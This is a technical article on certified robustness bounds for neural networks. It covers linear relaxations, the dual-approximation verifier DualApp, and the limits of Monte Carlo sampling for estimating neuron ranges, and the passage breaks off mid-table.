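# Monte Carlo sampling and gradient-based methods for certified bounds on neural networks: tightness and runtime

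## What a certified bound is and why neuron ranges decide how tight it is

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including untested ones. The usual test case is an image classifier, which computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. In many classifiers, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the label. Running the network on a few thousand altered images may reveal such a change, but finding none does not rule one out. There are infinitely many possible alterations, and Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that tests on finitely many inputs guarantee nothing about the others.

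A verifier is a program that tries to compute a certified bound, a limit on the network's output that provably holds for every input in a given region. A correct bound can still be useless if it is too far from the output's true minimum or maximum, and a close one can take a long time to compute. How close the bound is depends largely on how precisely the verifier can determine the range of values each neuron in the network takes. Two fast ways to estimate this range are to run random inputs through the network (the Monte Carlo method) and to move an input along each neuron's gradient (the gradient method).

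### The question as a minimum

Take an input x₀ that the network F labels c. The perturbation region is the set of all inputs within some distance ε of x₀. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, so with ε = 0.01 every pixel may move up or down by as much as 0.01, all of them at once, and the region is a box around x₀. The network is robust on that box if label c keeps the highest score everywhere in it. Write the margin at an input x as

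margin(x) = F_c(x) − (the largest score of any other label at x).

Robustness on the box then means that the minimum of the margin over the box is positive. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, express the margin as a single output node, so a verifier only has to show that this node's minimum is positive. It doesn't need to compute the minimum, because a proven positive lower bound is enough.

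### Why the exact answer is hard

Computing the minimum exactly is hard, even with the simplest common activation function, the ReLU, which maps an input z to max(0, z). Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. If we fix every neuron's state, the network becomes a linear function, which linear programming can minimise in polynomial time. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

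Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, used this observation to repair a flawed 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions one can check quickly. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a bad input exists. Certifying robustness means proving that none does.)

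The other half of their proof turns 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a network. A 3-SAT problem has n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. Two ReLUs per input compute |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches ½ only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. One more ReLU per clause computes a penalty that, at such inputs, is zero when the clause holds and positive when it fails. The output is the sum of the |xᵢ − ½| terms minus the penalties, so it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A fast way to tell whether the output can reach n/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Because the network has only one hidden layer and one output, the problem is this hard even for shallow networks.

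Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem also stays NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide when the input regions are boxes, as they are in practical robustness questions.

Smooth activation functions make verification harder. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), contains an exponential. Isac, Zohar and colleagues showed in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that, for a family of activations including the sigmoid, whether any algorithm can always decide verification correctly is equivalent to a problem in logic posed by Alfred Tarski, which had been open since the 1950s when they wrote. Allowing a small error tolerance brings the sigmoid case back to NP-complete.

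### Straight lines in place of curves

Practical verifiers mostly give up on always having an answer and keep soundness, which means never certifying something false. A sound verifier may fail to prove a network robust when it is robust. It then reports "unknown", and the user can't tell from that report whether a bad input exists or the bound was merely too loose. (Soundness normally refers to the network as a mathematical function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit floating-point rounding on the deployed machine and misled every verifier they tested.)

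The standard sound technique replaces each activation function with a linear relaxation. A neuron receives a number, its pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Suppose this number always lies between l and u. A linear relaxation is then a pair of straight lines h_L and h_U with

h_L(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ h_U(z) for every z in [l, u].

Where a sigmoid bends upwards over the whole interval, the tightest upper line is the chord joining the two endpoints and the tightest lower line is a tangent, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. Where it bends downwards, the tangent is the upper line and the chord is the lower one. A ReLU needs no approximation if its input interval [l, u] lies on one side of zero. If the interval straddles zero, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and any line through the origin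 with a slope between 0 and 1 can be the lower line.

More lines per neuron would fit the curve better. Two lines are the common choice because they allow a fast procedure, bound propagation, in place of a general linear-programming solver, a point that *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) makes explicitly. In its backward form the procedure goes like this:

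1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the margin, an output with a positive weight gets its lower line and an output with a negative weight gets its upper line.
3. Each line is a linear function of a pre-activation, and each pre-activation is a weighted sum of outputs one layer further back. Substitute, collect terms, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
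4. The result is a linear function a·x + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the box. Its minimum over the box is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), and that number is the certified bound.

The cruder alternative, interval arithmetic, propagates an independent interval for each neuron forward through the layers. It takes less computation but ignores that neurons share inputs and so can't all reach their extremes together. In a small ReLU network that Singh and colleagues work through, interval arithmetic places the correct score in [0.6, 2.3] and its rival in [−1.3, 1.6]. These intervals overlap, so the proof fails, but backward propagation on the same network shows that the correct score is always higher by at least 0.2.

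### True, outer and inner ranges

The procedure above took l and u for granted, and they are where the trouble starts. Three intervals are worth keeping apart for any neuron:

- The true range runs from the smallest to the largest pre-activation that the neuron takes over the perturbation region.
- An outer range is an interval that provably contains the true range.
- An inner range is an interval between values that actual inputs have reached, so it lies inside the true range.

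Finding a neuron's true range means minimising and maximising its pre-activation over the box, which is the verification problem with a hidden neuron in place of the output. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, say this takes at least as much computation as verification itself. Verifiers therefore compute outer ranges instead. They work layer by layer, applying bound propagation to each hidden neuron as if it were the output.

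This creates a feedback loop. Lines that enclose the curve over an interval also enclose it over any narrower interval inside it, so narrowing the interval keeps every valid line and usually allows better ones. Looser lines in one layer then give looser outer ranges in the next. *A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves both effects, so small errors in early layers lead to larger ones in later layers.

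### A network small enough to check by hand

Xue and colleagues illustrate the loop with a sigmoid network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its neurons have these pre-activations:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂ in the first hidden layer
- x₅ = σ(x₃) + 3σ(x₄) and x₆ = −σ(x₃) + 2σ(x₄) in the second

The outputs are y₁ = σ(x₅) − σ(x₆) and y₂ = −2σ(x₅) + σ(x₆).

The ranges of x₃ and x₄ are exactly [−2, 2], since no activation function has intervened yet. On that interval the example uses the tangents at the two endpoints, which gives upper lines 0.104z + 0.670 and lower lines 0.104z + 0.327. Putting the upper lines into x₅ yields

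x₅ ≤ 0.104(x₁ + x₂) + 0.670 + 3[0.104(x₁ − x₂) + 0.670] = 0.416x₁ − 0.208x₂ + 2.680,

which is at most 3.304, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. At that very input x₅ is in fact 3.142. (Plain interval arithmetic would give 3.523, because it lets x₃ and x₄ both equal 2, which no input achieves.) Carrying on in the same way produces the outer ranges below. The last column is the extra length of the outer range as a share of the true one.

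| | True range | Outer range | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 0% |
| x₅ | [0.857, 3.142] | [0.684, 3.304] | 14.66% |
| x₆ | [−0.266, 1.266] | [−0.432, 1.429] | 21.47% |
| y₁ | [0.127, 0.392] | [0.039, 0.495] | 72.08% |

In this network of four hidden neurons, an overestimate of 15 to 21% in the second layer grows to 72% at the output. If we redraw the lines for x₅ and x₆ by the same rule, tangent above and chord below, on their true ranges instead of their outer ones, the bound on y₁ shrinks to about [0.07, 0.48], an overestimate of a little over 50%. Better ranges for these two neurons therefore remove a good part of the slack, and the rest comes from using straight lines.

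The example is not unusual. Xue and colleagues tested four existing relaxations on 50,000 variants of this network with different weights and input intervals. Most of the output overestimates were between 50% and 100%, and more than a tenth were above 300%.

A bound this loose can still prove robustness when the margin is wide. Here the outer range of y₂ goes no higher than −0.746, well below y₁'s lower bound of 0.039, so the proof succeeds. If the rival label instead had a constant score of 0.1, the network would still be robust, because y₁ never drops below 0.127, but the lower bound of 0.039 would be too loose to prove it.

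### Two measures of tightness

Experiments usually report one of two measures of what a verifier can prove, and rarely report neuron ranges directly. The certified radius of an input is the largest ε for which the verifier proves the classification unchanged. Several papers call it the "certified lower bound", and papers generally average it over a sample of test inputs. A verifier handles only one ε at a time, so finding the radius takes a search. Xue and colleagues start at ε = 0.05 and adjust it 15 times by bisection. The verified ratio is the share of test inputs that the verifier proves robust at an ε fixed in advance.

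For a given network, a larger certified radius or verified ratio means tighter bounds, but a percentage gain in one can't be converted directly into a percentage gain in the other. If many inputs have certified radii just below the chosen ε, a verifier that lengthens every radius by 5% might multiply the verified ratio several times, while at a much smaller ε the same improvement might not change the ratio at all.

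### What running inputs can and cannot establish

Both the Monte Carlo method and the gradient method produce inner ranges, since every value they record comes from an input that was actually run. An inner range is often very close to the true one, but it is not a proof. In the small network, running the four corner inputs, where x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1, gives x₆ a range of −0.262 to 1.262. The true maximum, 1.266, lies on an edge of the square, near x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = −1. A chord drawn as the lower line on the corner range would pass above the sigmoid between 1.262 and 1.266, so any certificate built on it would rest on a false inequality. The error is tiny here, but nobody could tell that from the four runs alone. A verifier can still use an inner range to choose its lines, provided it checks them against the outer range before relying on them, which is the idea of dual approximation.

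## Using reachable values to tighten a sound relaxation

Most verifiers use the outer range alone to decide where a line should touch the activation function and whether that line is sound. Dual approximation uses the inner range for the first decision and the outer range for the second. Wu and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, and Xue and colleagues developed it further in 2023. Their verifier, DualApp, handles networks with S-shaped activation functions (sigmoid, tanh and arctan), which bend upwards below zero and downwards above it.

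### How ranges and lines depend on each other

Xue and colleagues prove one theorem for each half of the feedback loop between ranges and lines. The first theorem is that narrowing an outer range never forces a verifier to use worse lines, because the old lines stay valid.

Wu and colleagues tried to prove a stronger result. They lower the upper line by as much as the activation function's maximum has fallen, but this step is invalid. On [−2, 2], for instance, the line 0.204z + 0.527 lies above the sigmoid and touches it near z = 0.92. If the range shrinks to [−1.5, 1.5], the sigmoid's maximum falls by 0.063, but lowering the line by 0.063 would put it below the curve at the touching point. The theorem still holds, though it doesn't guarantee a strict improvement.

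The second theorem is that closer lines in one layer give narrower outer ranges in the next, provided the lines are closer over the whole outer range. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fastened CROWN* that backward bound propagation finds the exact optimum of the linear program defined by its lines, as long as every bound in the calculation uses the same two lines for a given neuron. Under this condition, the bound can't get worse when a line moves closer everywhere, because the move can only remove points from the program's feasible set. If two candidate lines cross, each is closer on only part of the range, so the theorem doesn't apply.

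The lines usually cross, and intuition about such cases is unreliable. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a small network that is robust if the difference between its two outputs is always positive. The lines that leave the least area between them and the curve bound this difference to [−0.079, 6.073], so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of the range leave much more area, but they give [0.177, 5.817], so the proof succeeds.

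Both choices are single-range relaxations, which depend only on the outer range. Zhang and colleagues built the second one into a verifier called NeWise. Its upper tangent touches the curve at the upper end of the outer range, so the line never rises above the neuron's largest possible output. They proved that this choice gives the tightest output bounds possible with two lines per neuron if the network is monotone, meaning that all weights after the first layer are non-negative and the weights leaving any one input share a sign. In such a network every neuron reaches its maximum at the same input, so the upper bound depends on the height of each neuron's upper line at the upper end of its outer range.

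Most trained networks aren't monotone, and a neuron may never come near the end of its outer range, because that end includes the looseness accumulated over all the earlier layers. The inner range avoids this looseness because it comes from running the network itself, without relaxation. Wu and colleagues prove that where the curve bends downwards, at every value the neuron actually takes, the tangent at the true upper end lies on or below every tangent that touches further out. The true end is unknown, so they use the end of the inner range instead.

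### The three cases

Write [L, U] for the outer range and [p, q] for the inner range, so that L ≤ p ≤ q ≤ U. Let k be the slope of the chord over the outer range:

k = (σ(U) − σ(L)) / (U − L).

This is the curve's average slope over the range. An S-shaped curve has its lowest slope at one of the two ends, so the end slopes can't both exceed k. Leaving ties aside, three cases remain:

- **Case I: σ′(L) < k < σ′(U).** The curve mostly bends upwards. The upper line is the chord, h_U(z) = σ(L) + k(z − L), and the lower line is the tangent at the lower inner end, h_L(z) = σ(p) + σ′(p)(z − p).
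- **Case II: σ′(L) > k > σ′(U).** The curve mostly bends downwards. The lower line is the chord, h_L(z) = σ(L) + k(z − L), and the upper line is the tangent at the upper inner end, h_U(z) = σ(q) + σ′(q)(z − q).
- **Case III: σ′(L) < k and σ′(U) < k.** The chord crosses the curve, so neither line can use it. The upper line is the tangent at q and the lower line is the tangent at p, with the same formulas as above.

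NeWise uses the same three cases with L and U in place of p and q. Both methods draw chords between the ends of the outer range, so the inner range can improve only the tangents.

NeWise's tangents are always sound, but a tangent at an inner end needs a check. For an upper line that touches at q > 0, one comparison is enough. Above zero the curve bends downwards, so the tangent stays above it there. Below zero the curve bends upwards, so over the stretch from L to 0 the gap between line and curve is smallest at one of the two ends. The gap at 0 is positive, which leaves L:

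σ(q) + σ′(q)(L − q) ≥ σ(L).

If this fails, the verifier needs a safe tangent. For an upper line, that is the line that passes through the curve's left end (L, σ(L)) and touches the curve further right, at the point d where

σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(L)) / (d − L).

The tangent at q passes the check exactly when q is at least d, so the verifier finds d once by binary search and compares q with it. Lower lines work the same way in mirror image, with a safe tangent through (U, σ(U)).

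*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* gives a more general test that doesn't rely on the S shape. For a given slope m, the lowest valid upper line has the intercept max(σ(z) − mz) over the outer range, and the maximum must occur at L, at U or at a point where the curve's slope is m. The sigmoid has at most two such points, so four evaluations suffice. The same calculation can repair an invalid line by shifting it up until it is valid. For an S-shaped curve, this repair gives a looser bound than the safe tangent, because a rejected tangent that has been shifted passes through (L, σ(L)) with a steeper slope and so lies above the safe tangent everywhere to the right of L. Shifting is more useful for activation functions that nobody has divided into cases by hand.

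### One neuron worked through

Take x₆ = −σ(x₃) + 2σ(x₄) from the small network. The earlier calculation used flat lines with slope 0.104 for x₃ and x₄. Wu and colleagues also try a closer single-range relaxation, which on [−2, 2] gives the upper line 0.204z + 0.527 and the lower line 0.204z + 0.473. The bound on x₆ becomes

x₆ ≤ −(0.204x₃ + 0.473) + 2(0.204x₄ + 0.527) = 0.204x₁ − 0.612x₂ + 0.581,

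which is at most 1.398 (before rounding) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The lower end works out similarly, and the outer range shrinks from [−0.432, 1.429] to [−0.399, 1.398]. The true range is [−0.266, 1.266].

The slopes at the outer ends are 0.240 on the left and 0.159 on the right, and the chord's slope is 0.223. This is case II, even though the range straddles zero. Suppose the inner range has found the true maximum, 1.266. The sigmoid there is 0.780 with slope 0.172, so the tangent is 0.172z + 0.563. At the left outer end, −0.399, this line has height 0.494 and the sigmoid 0.402, so the tangent passes with room to spare. (The safe tangent touches at about d = 0.2, so any touching point above that would pass too.)

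NeWise's tangent on the same outer range is 0.159z + 0.580, which touches at 1.398. Its height at −0.399 is 0.516, so the dual line removes about a fifth of the gap there. The two lines cross at 1.33. Above that, the dual line is higher by less than 0.001, but x₆ never reaches those values.

The inner range also does not need to be exact. The highest value that the four corner inputs reached was 1.262, and the tangent at that point, 0.172z + 0.562, also lies above the sigmoid over the whole outer range.

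Treating x₅ in the same way gives a new bound on the output y₁, whose true range is [0.127, 0.392]. The closer single-range relaxation gives [0.033, 0.476], an overestimate of 67.17%. Dual approximation reduces the overestimate by 9.74 percentage points to about 57.4%, with a bound of roughly [0.04, 0.46]. For the other output, y₂, the overestimate falls by only 0.27 points, from 48.54% to 48.27%. Dual approximation could help at only two neurons because the ranges of x₃ and x₄ were already exact.

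### Why a bad inner range can't make a certificate false

The soundness proof goes through the network layer by layer:

1. In the first hidden layer each pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so its outer range is exact.
2. Suppose that the outer ranges in every layer so far contain the true ranges. Each line that the verifier picks encloses the activation function over the outer range. For a chord this follows from the slopes, for an inner-end tangent from the check, and for a safe tangent from its construction. So h_L(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ h_U(z) holds for every value z that the neuron takes, whatever the input in the perturbation region.
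3. Bound propagation replaces each neuron's output with a line on the correct side. The resulting outer ranges for the next layer therefore contain the true ranges as well.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to the output gives a bound that holds for every input in the region.

The inner range only affects which of several valid lines the verifier picks, so soundness doesn't depend on it. If the random inputs miss a neuron's extremes, or the gradient points the wrong way, the certified radius may be smaller, but it is still correct. Two runs of the Monte Carlo method with different random inputs can therefore give different certified radii for the same image, and both will be correct.

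The certificates are thus deterministic for both ways of finding the inner range. Xue and colleagues describe the soundness of the sampling approach as statistical in their related-work section, but their appendix proves it without any probabilistic argument. The appendix is correct, provided that the safe tangent really is safe.

### Which end the safe tangent must pass through

The printed rule for upper lines in cases II and III appears to be wrong. Both papers draw the fallback tangent through the left end of the inner range, (p, σ(p)), but the proof requires it to pass through the left end of the outer range, (L, σ(L)).

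Suppose a neuron has the outer range [−2, 2] and the inner range [−1.5, 0.6]. At z = −2, the tangent at 0.6 has height 0.051, which is below the sigmoid's height of 0.119. The tangent therefore fails the check, and the verifier needs a fallback. The heights below are for the curve and the two candidates.

| z | −2 | −1.75 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.119 | 0.148 | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
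| Tangent through the inner end | 0.072 | 0.127 | 0.182 | 0.514 | 0.734 | 0.955 |
| Tangent through the outer end | 0.119 | 0.170 | 0.221 | 0.527 | 0.731 | 0.935 |

To the left of its touching point near 0.71, the first tangent stays above the sigmoid until the two meet at −1.5. Further left, the sigmoid levels off towards zero while the line keeps dropping at 0.22 per unit, so the line is not an upper bound between −2 and −1.5. The neuron may never take a value there, but the verifier has not proved this; otherwise its outer range would have been narrower.

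The check goes wrong in the same way if the verifier computes d from the inner end. The threshold for accepting a tangent then drops from 0.92 to 0.71, so a tangent at 0.8 passes even though its height at −2 is only 0.091.

The error is probably a slip in notation. Wu and colleagues call case II the mirror image of case I, and in case I the fallback for the lower line passes through the outer end. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced the bound propagation method CROWN, gives the standard rule, which draws the upper tangent through the left end of the proven outer range whenever that range straddles zero. With the outer end in the formula, the soundness proof holds. Software that followed the printed formula could certify a false property, but only if some neuron took values outside its inner range.

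### Where the tangent should touch

A tangent at an inner end is sound, but the small network shows that it may not be the best choice. Running only the input x₁ = x₂ = 0 gives the worst possible inner ranges, the single points x₅ = 2 and x₆ = 0.5. The tangents at these points are both valid, and they put y₁ in about [0.04, 0.43]. The overestimate is below 50%, compared with 57.4% from accurate inner ranges.

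With accurate inner ranges, the upper bound of 0.46 comes from the input x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, where x₅ is at its minimum of 0.857. The upper line for x₅ touches the sigmoid at the maximum, 3.142, and lies 0.17 above it at 0.857. The tangent at 2 lies only 0.06 above the sigmoid there. A tangent at the upper end of the range is most accurate when the neuron is near its maximum, but the largest bound on the output may come from an input where the neuron is near its minimum.

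This is consistent with the theorem behind the method, which compares the tangent at the true end only with tangents that touch further out. Tangents that touch further in cross the one at the true end, so which is better depends on the weights in later layers. The best line can differ from one later neuron to the next, so Lyu and colleagues chose a separate set of lines in the preceding layers for each neuron. Zhang and colleagues showed that finding the best lines for the whole network at once is a non-convex optimisation problem. Fixed rules for single neurons take less computation, but their ranking varies. When Zhang and colleagues compared three earlier verifiers on 20 networks, one came first on 13 and another on the other 7.

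The inner-end rule is a heuristic of this kind, and it does better on trained networks than the small example suggests. Across 17 sigmoid networks, Wu and colleagues found only one case in which any of four other verifiers certified a larger average radius than DualApp.

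## The Monte Carlo method: random inputs and the values they reach

The Monte Carlo method finds the inner ranges of all the hidden neurons from one set of random inputs. Wu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues give the same algorithm, which takes a network, an input x₀, a distance ε and a number of samples n:

1. Draw n inputs uniformly from the box of all inputs within ε of x₀.
2. Give every hidden neuron a starting minimum of +∞ and a starting maximum of −∞.
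3. Run one of the inputs through the network. At each hidden neuron, compare the pre-activation with the stored minimum and maximum, and update them if it lies outside.
4. Repeat step 3 for the remaining inputs. Each neuron's final minimum and maximum are the ends p and q of its inner range.

(The 2022 paper printed the two starting values the wrong way round, which would leave every range infinite. The 2023 paper corrected this.)

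One run takes about one multiplication per connection. If layer i has kᵢ neurons and k₀ is the number of inputs, n runs take on the order of n(k₁k₀ + k₂k₁ + …) steps. A fully connected network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons needs 784 × 100 + 4 × 100 × 100 = 118,400 multiplications per run, or about 118 million for a thousand runs. Convolutional layers need fewer than the formula gives, because each neuron connects to only a small patch of the previous layer.

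The Monte Carlo method uses the same n runs for all the neurons, while the gradient method has to build separate inputs for each one. But the inner ranges depend on ε, so a search for the certified radius that tries 15 values of ε needs 15 sets of runs.

### Two inputs

With only two inputs, random sampling works very well. In the small network from the earlier sections, the neuron x₅ = σ(x₁ + x₂) + 3σ(x₁ − x₂) reaches its maximum of 3.142 at the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. Near that corner, x₅ falls by about 0.56 per unit as x₁ moves inwards, but at first by only about 0.06 per unit as x₂ moves inwards. The inputs that bring x₅ within 0.02 of its maximum therefore form a region about 0.035 wide and 0.22 long, roughly a thousandth of the square's area.

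On average, one in a thousand random inputs lands in that sliver. With a thousand inputs, the sampled maximum is on average about 0.018 below the true maximum, which is 0.8% of the length of the true range. Ten thousand inputs would reduce this average gap to about 0.005. By symmetry, the average gaps at the minimum are the same.

### Hundreds of inputs

Image classifiers have far more inputs. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, so the box has 784 dimensions. Neither DualApp paper calculates how much of a neuron's range a thousand samples cover in that many dimensions. The calculation is short for a neuron whose pre-activation is linear in the inputs, with the same weight w on each.

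At one corner of the box, every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the pre-activation, which rises by 784wε, half the length of the true range. In a random input, each pixel moves independently by a random amount between −ε and ε, with a standard deviation of ε/√3, and most of the movements cancel. Their weighted sum has a standard deviation of wε√(784/3), or about 16.2wε, so the corner lies 48.5 standard deviations from the middle of the range.

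The distribution of a sum of 784 independent terms is very close to normal, and the largest of a thousand normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The sampled maximum is therefore about 7% (3.24/48.5) of the way from the middle of the range to its end. For d inputs the share is about 3.24/√(3d). Taking more samples raises this share very little, as the table shows for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each.

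| Samples | Average sampled maximum, in standard deviations | Share of half-range, 784 inputs | Share of half-range, 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 10.0% | 5.1% |

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded terms can stray from its mean, gives a guarantee that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. The chance that one random input gets at least a share s of the way to the end is at most exp(−s²d/2). For s = 0.45 and d = 784 this is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. (A single gradient step of the length that Xue and colleagues recommend would get 45% of the way on this neuron.)

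With the same thousand samples, a further random input has only a 2 in 1,001 chance of giving a value outside the sampled range. The inner range therefore contains about 99.8% of the values that random inputs produce, although it covers 7% of the possible values. Marzari and colleagues build a statistical guarantee on the 99.8% figure, but a tangent that should touch at the true end of the range depends on the 7% figure.

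A verifier wouldn't need to sample a linear neuron, because the true range follows directly from the weights. The linear case is still relevant because deeper neurons are often close to linear over a small box, and the entries of their gradient then act as the weights. Equal weights are the worst case for sampling, but the share is only slightly higher with normally distributed random weights, about 8% instead of 7%.

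The number of inputs that affect the neuron matters more. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a neuron in the second layer depends on only 25 pixels. If those pixels had equal weights, a thousand samples would get a little over a third of the way to the end of the neuron's range. Sampling should therefore give much better inner ranges in the early layers of convolutional networks than in fully connected ones.

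### A test against exact ranges

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *CAPM* when they were looking for where their verifier lost precision. They planned to compare its outer range at each layer with the true range, which they would estimate by running random inputs. They tested the estimate on a network with a single linear layer, where a convex optimisation solver can find the exact range.

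With three inputs, the sampled and exact ranges coincided. With 784 inputs, four outputs and ε = 0.1, a million samples, a thousand times as many as DualApp uses, left a large gap at the outputs. The calculation above suggests they would still cover only about a tenth of the range. Bai and colleagues concluded that random sampling can't replace a verifier. They also pointed out that sampling underestimates the true range, so a verifier judged against sampled ranges looks looser than it is.

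Random sampling does badly on a linear neuron because the random changes to the pixels cancel in its weighted sum. The neuron's maximum is at one known corner of the input box, which the signs of the weights identify, so nobody has to search the others. Explaining the gap by the number of corners, which is 2⁷⁸⁴ or about 10²³⁶ for a 784-dimensional box, is therefore slightly misleading.

### Why a thousand samples seem to be enough

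Xue and colleagues measured the effect of the sample count using eight networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size. The certified radius rose with the sample count and levelled off at around 1,000 samples, while the running time grew in proportion to the sample count. They used 1,000 samples in their other experiments.

The whole rise was tiny. The vertical axes of three of their plots, which show sample counts up to at least 1,750, cover only these values:

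| Network | Certified radius | Largest possible rise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.05303 to 0.05310 | 0.13% | about 1 to 6 s |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 200, MNIST | 0.02839 to 0.02843 | 0.14% | about 2 to 14 s |
| Convolutional, Fashion MNIST | 0.08328 to 0.08331 | 0.04% | about 1 to 4 s |

On these networks a user in a hurry could take a few hundred samples and lose almost nothing.

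Xue and colleagues read the plateau as a sign that the inner range "cannot be improved by simply running more simulations", and Wu and colleagues had explained it the same way. The plots don't support this, because they show the certified radius and the time, not the ranges. For the linear neuron above, going from 1,000 to 1,750 samples would raise the coverage from 6.7% to about 7.0% of the half-range. Any curve that depends on such slow growth looks flat, even when more than 90% of the half-range remains uncovered.

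The soundness check also contributes to the plateau. Suppose the linear neuron has the outer range [−2, 2]. A thousand samples then give an inner range of about [−0.13, 0.13], but the threshold for a valid upper tangent on this outer range is 0.92. Random inputs essentially never reach this threshold, so the verifier uses the safe tangent instead, and extra samples don't change it.

An inner range that is too short doesn't always reduce the certified radius. One network tested in both papers is fully connected, with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. Its hidden pre-activations are linear in the pixels, so the outer ranges are exact. With exact inner ranges too, DualApp would use the same tangents as NeWise, at the ends of the outer range. With 1,000 samples, DualApp certified an average radius of 0.03616, compared with 0.03284 for NeWise. If NeWise works as the two papers describe, this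 10% gain comes entirely from inner ranges that are too short.

VeriNet, a verifier that picks the lines with the least area between them and the curve, reached 0.03560 on the same network, much closer to DualApp. This is plausible because, where the curve bends only one way, the tangent with the least area touches at the middle of the range, and the sampled range of a neuron with hundreds of inputs stays close to the middle. On such networks, the Monte Carlo version of DualApp probably helps more by keeping the tangents away from the true ends of the range than by finding those ends. Running x₀ alone would be a natural baseline, since it takes a single pass and gives an inner range of one point. If the certified radius hardly changed, most of the thousand samples would be unnecessary.

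### Better ways to reach the extremes

Drawing random corners of the box instead of interior points improves the method with little extra computation. Each pixel then moves up or down by the full ε, which raises the standard deviation of the sum by a factor of √3. On the linear neuron with 784 inputs, a thousand corners would get about 12% of the way to the end of the range instead of 7%. Sampling only corners can miss a maximum that lies elsewhere, as happens with x₆ in the small network, but the shortfall there was only 0.004.

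Extreme value theory can also estimate a maximum that no sample has reached. It describes how the largest values in a sample are distributed, and if the quantity has a finite upper limit, a fitted distribution gives an estimate of that limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes CLEVER, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues that estimates the maximum size of a network's gradient near an input. CLEVER samples gradients there, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest ones and takes the end-point of that distribution as the maximum. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies the same theory to a network's largest error on a bounded region.

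A verifier could do this for each neuron's pre-activation, and an estimate that overshot the true end would still be sound. But the extrapolation fails when there are many inputs. For the linear neuron, the probability that a sample falls within a distance t of the maximum shrinks like t⁷⁸⁴ as t approaches zero. In the usual parametrisation, this corresponds to a shape parameter of −1/784, or about −0.001, and a value of zero or more would mean that there is no upper limit. A fit to the hundred largest of a thousand samples has a standard error of about 0.1 in this parameter, so the estimated end could be almost anywhere.

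Recent work on dynamical systems suggests that no way of processing random samples can avoid the problem in general. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara et al., 2026) studies how well the set of states a system can reach can be estimated from simulations with random starting states. The estimate must come within a distance r of every reachable state and extend no more than r beyond the reachable set. In n dimensions, the number of samples this takes grows like (1/r)ⁿ, and the paper proves that no method using only independent random samples can manage with much fewer in the worst case.

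Their proof assumed starting sets without outward corners, which rules out boxes. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to sets with corners, where sampling performs worse. A sharp corner fills only a small fraction of any small ball around its tip, so few uniform samples land near it. For an n-dimensional box, this fraction is (½)ⁿ.

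The theorem doesn't apply directly to neuron ranges, because it concerns the shape of a whole set, while a verifier needs only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If a neuron depends on a single pixel, its range is easy to estimate by sampling, however many other pixels there are. For the neuron with equal weights, though, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the number of samples needed similarly grows exponentially with d. Reaching a fraction s of the distance from the centre of the range to an endpoint takes on the order of exp(s²d/2) samples or more.

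Liu and colleagues also tried targeted sampling, which uses the end states found so far to choose new starting states that should land further out. They compared it with uniform sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, whose states have four, six and eight dimensions, and measured how quickly the error fell as the number of samples grew. From their fitted rates one can work out how many times more samples it takes to halve the error:

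| Dimensions | Uniform sampling | Targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
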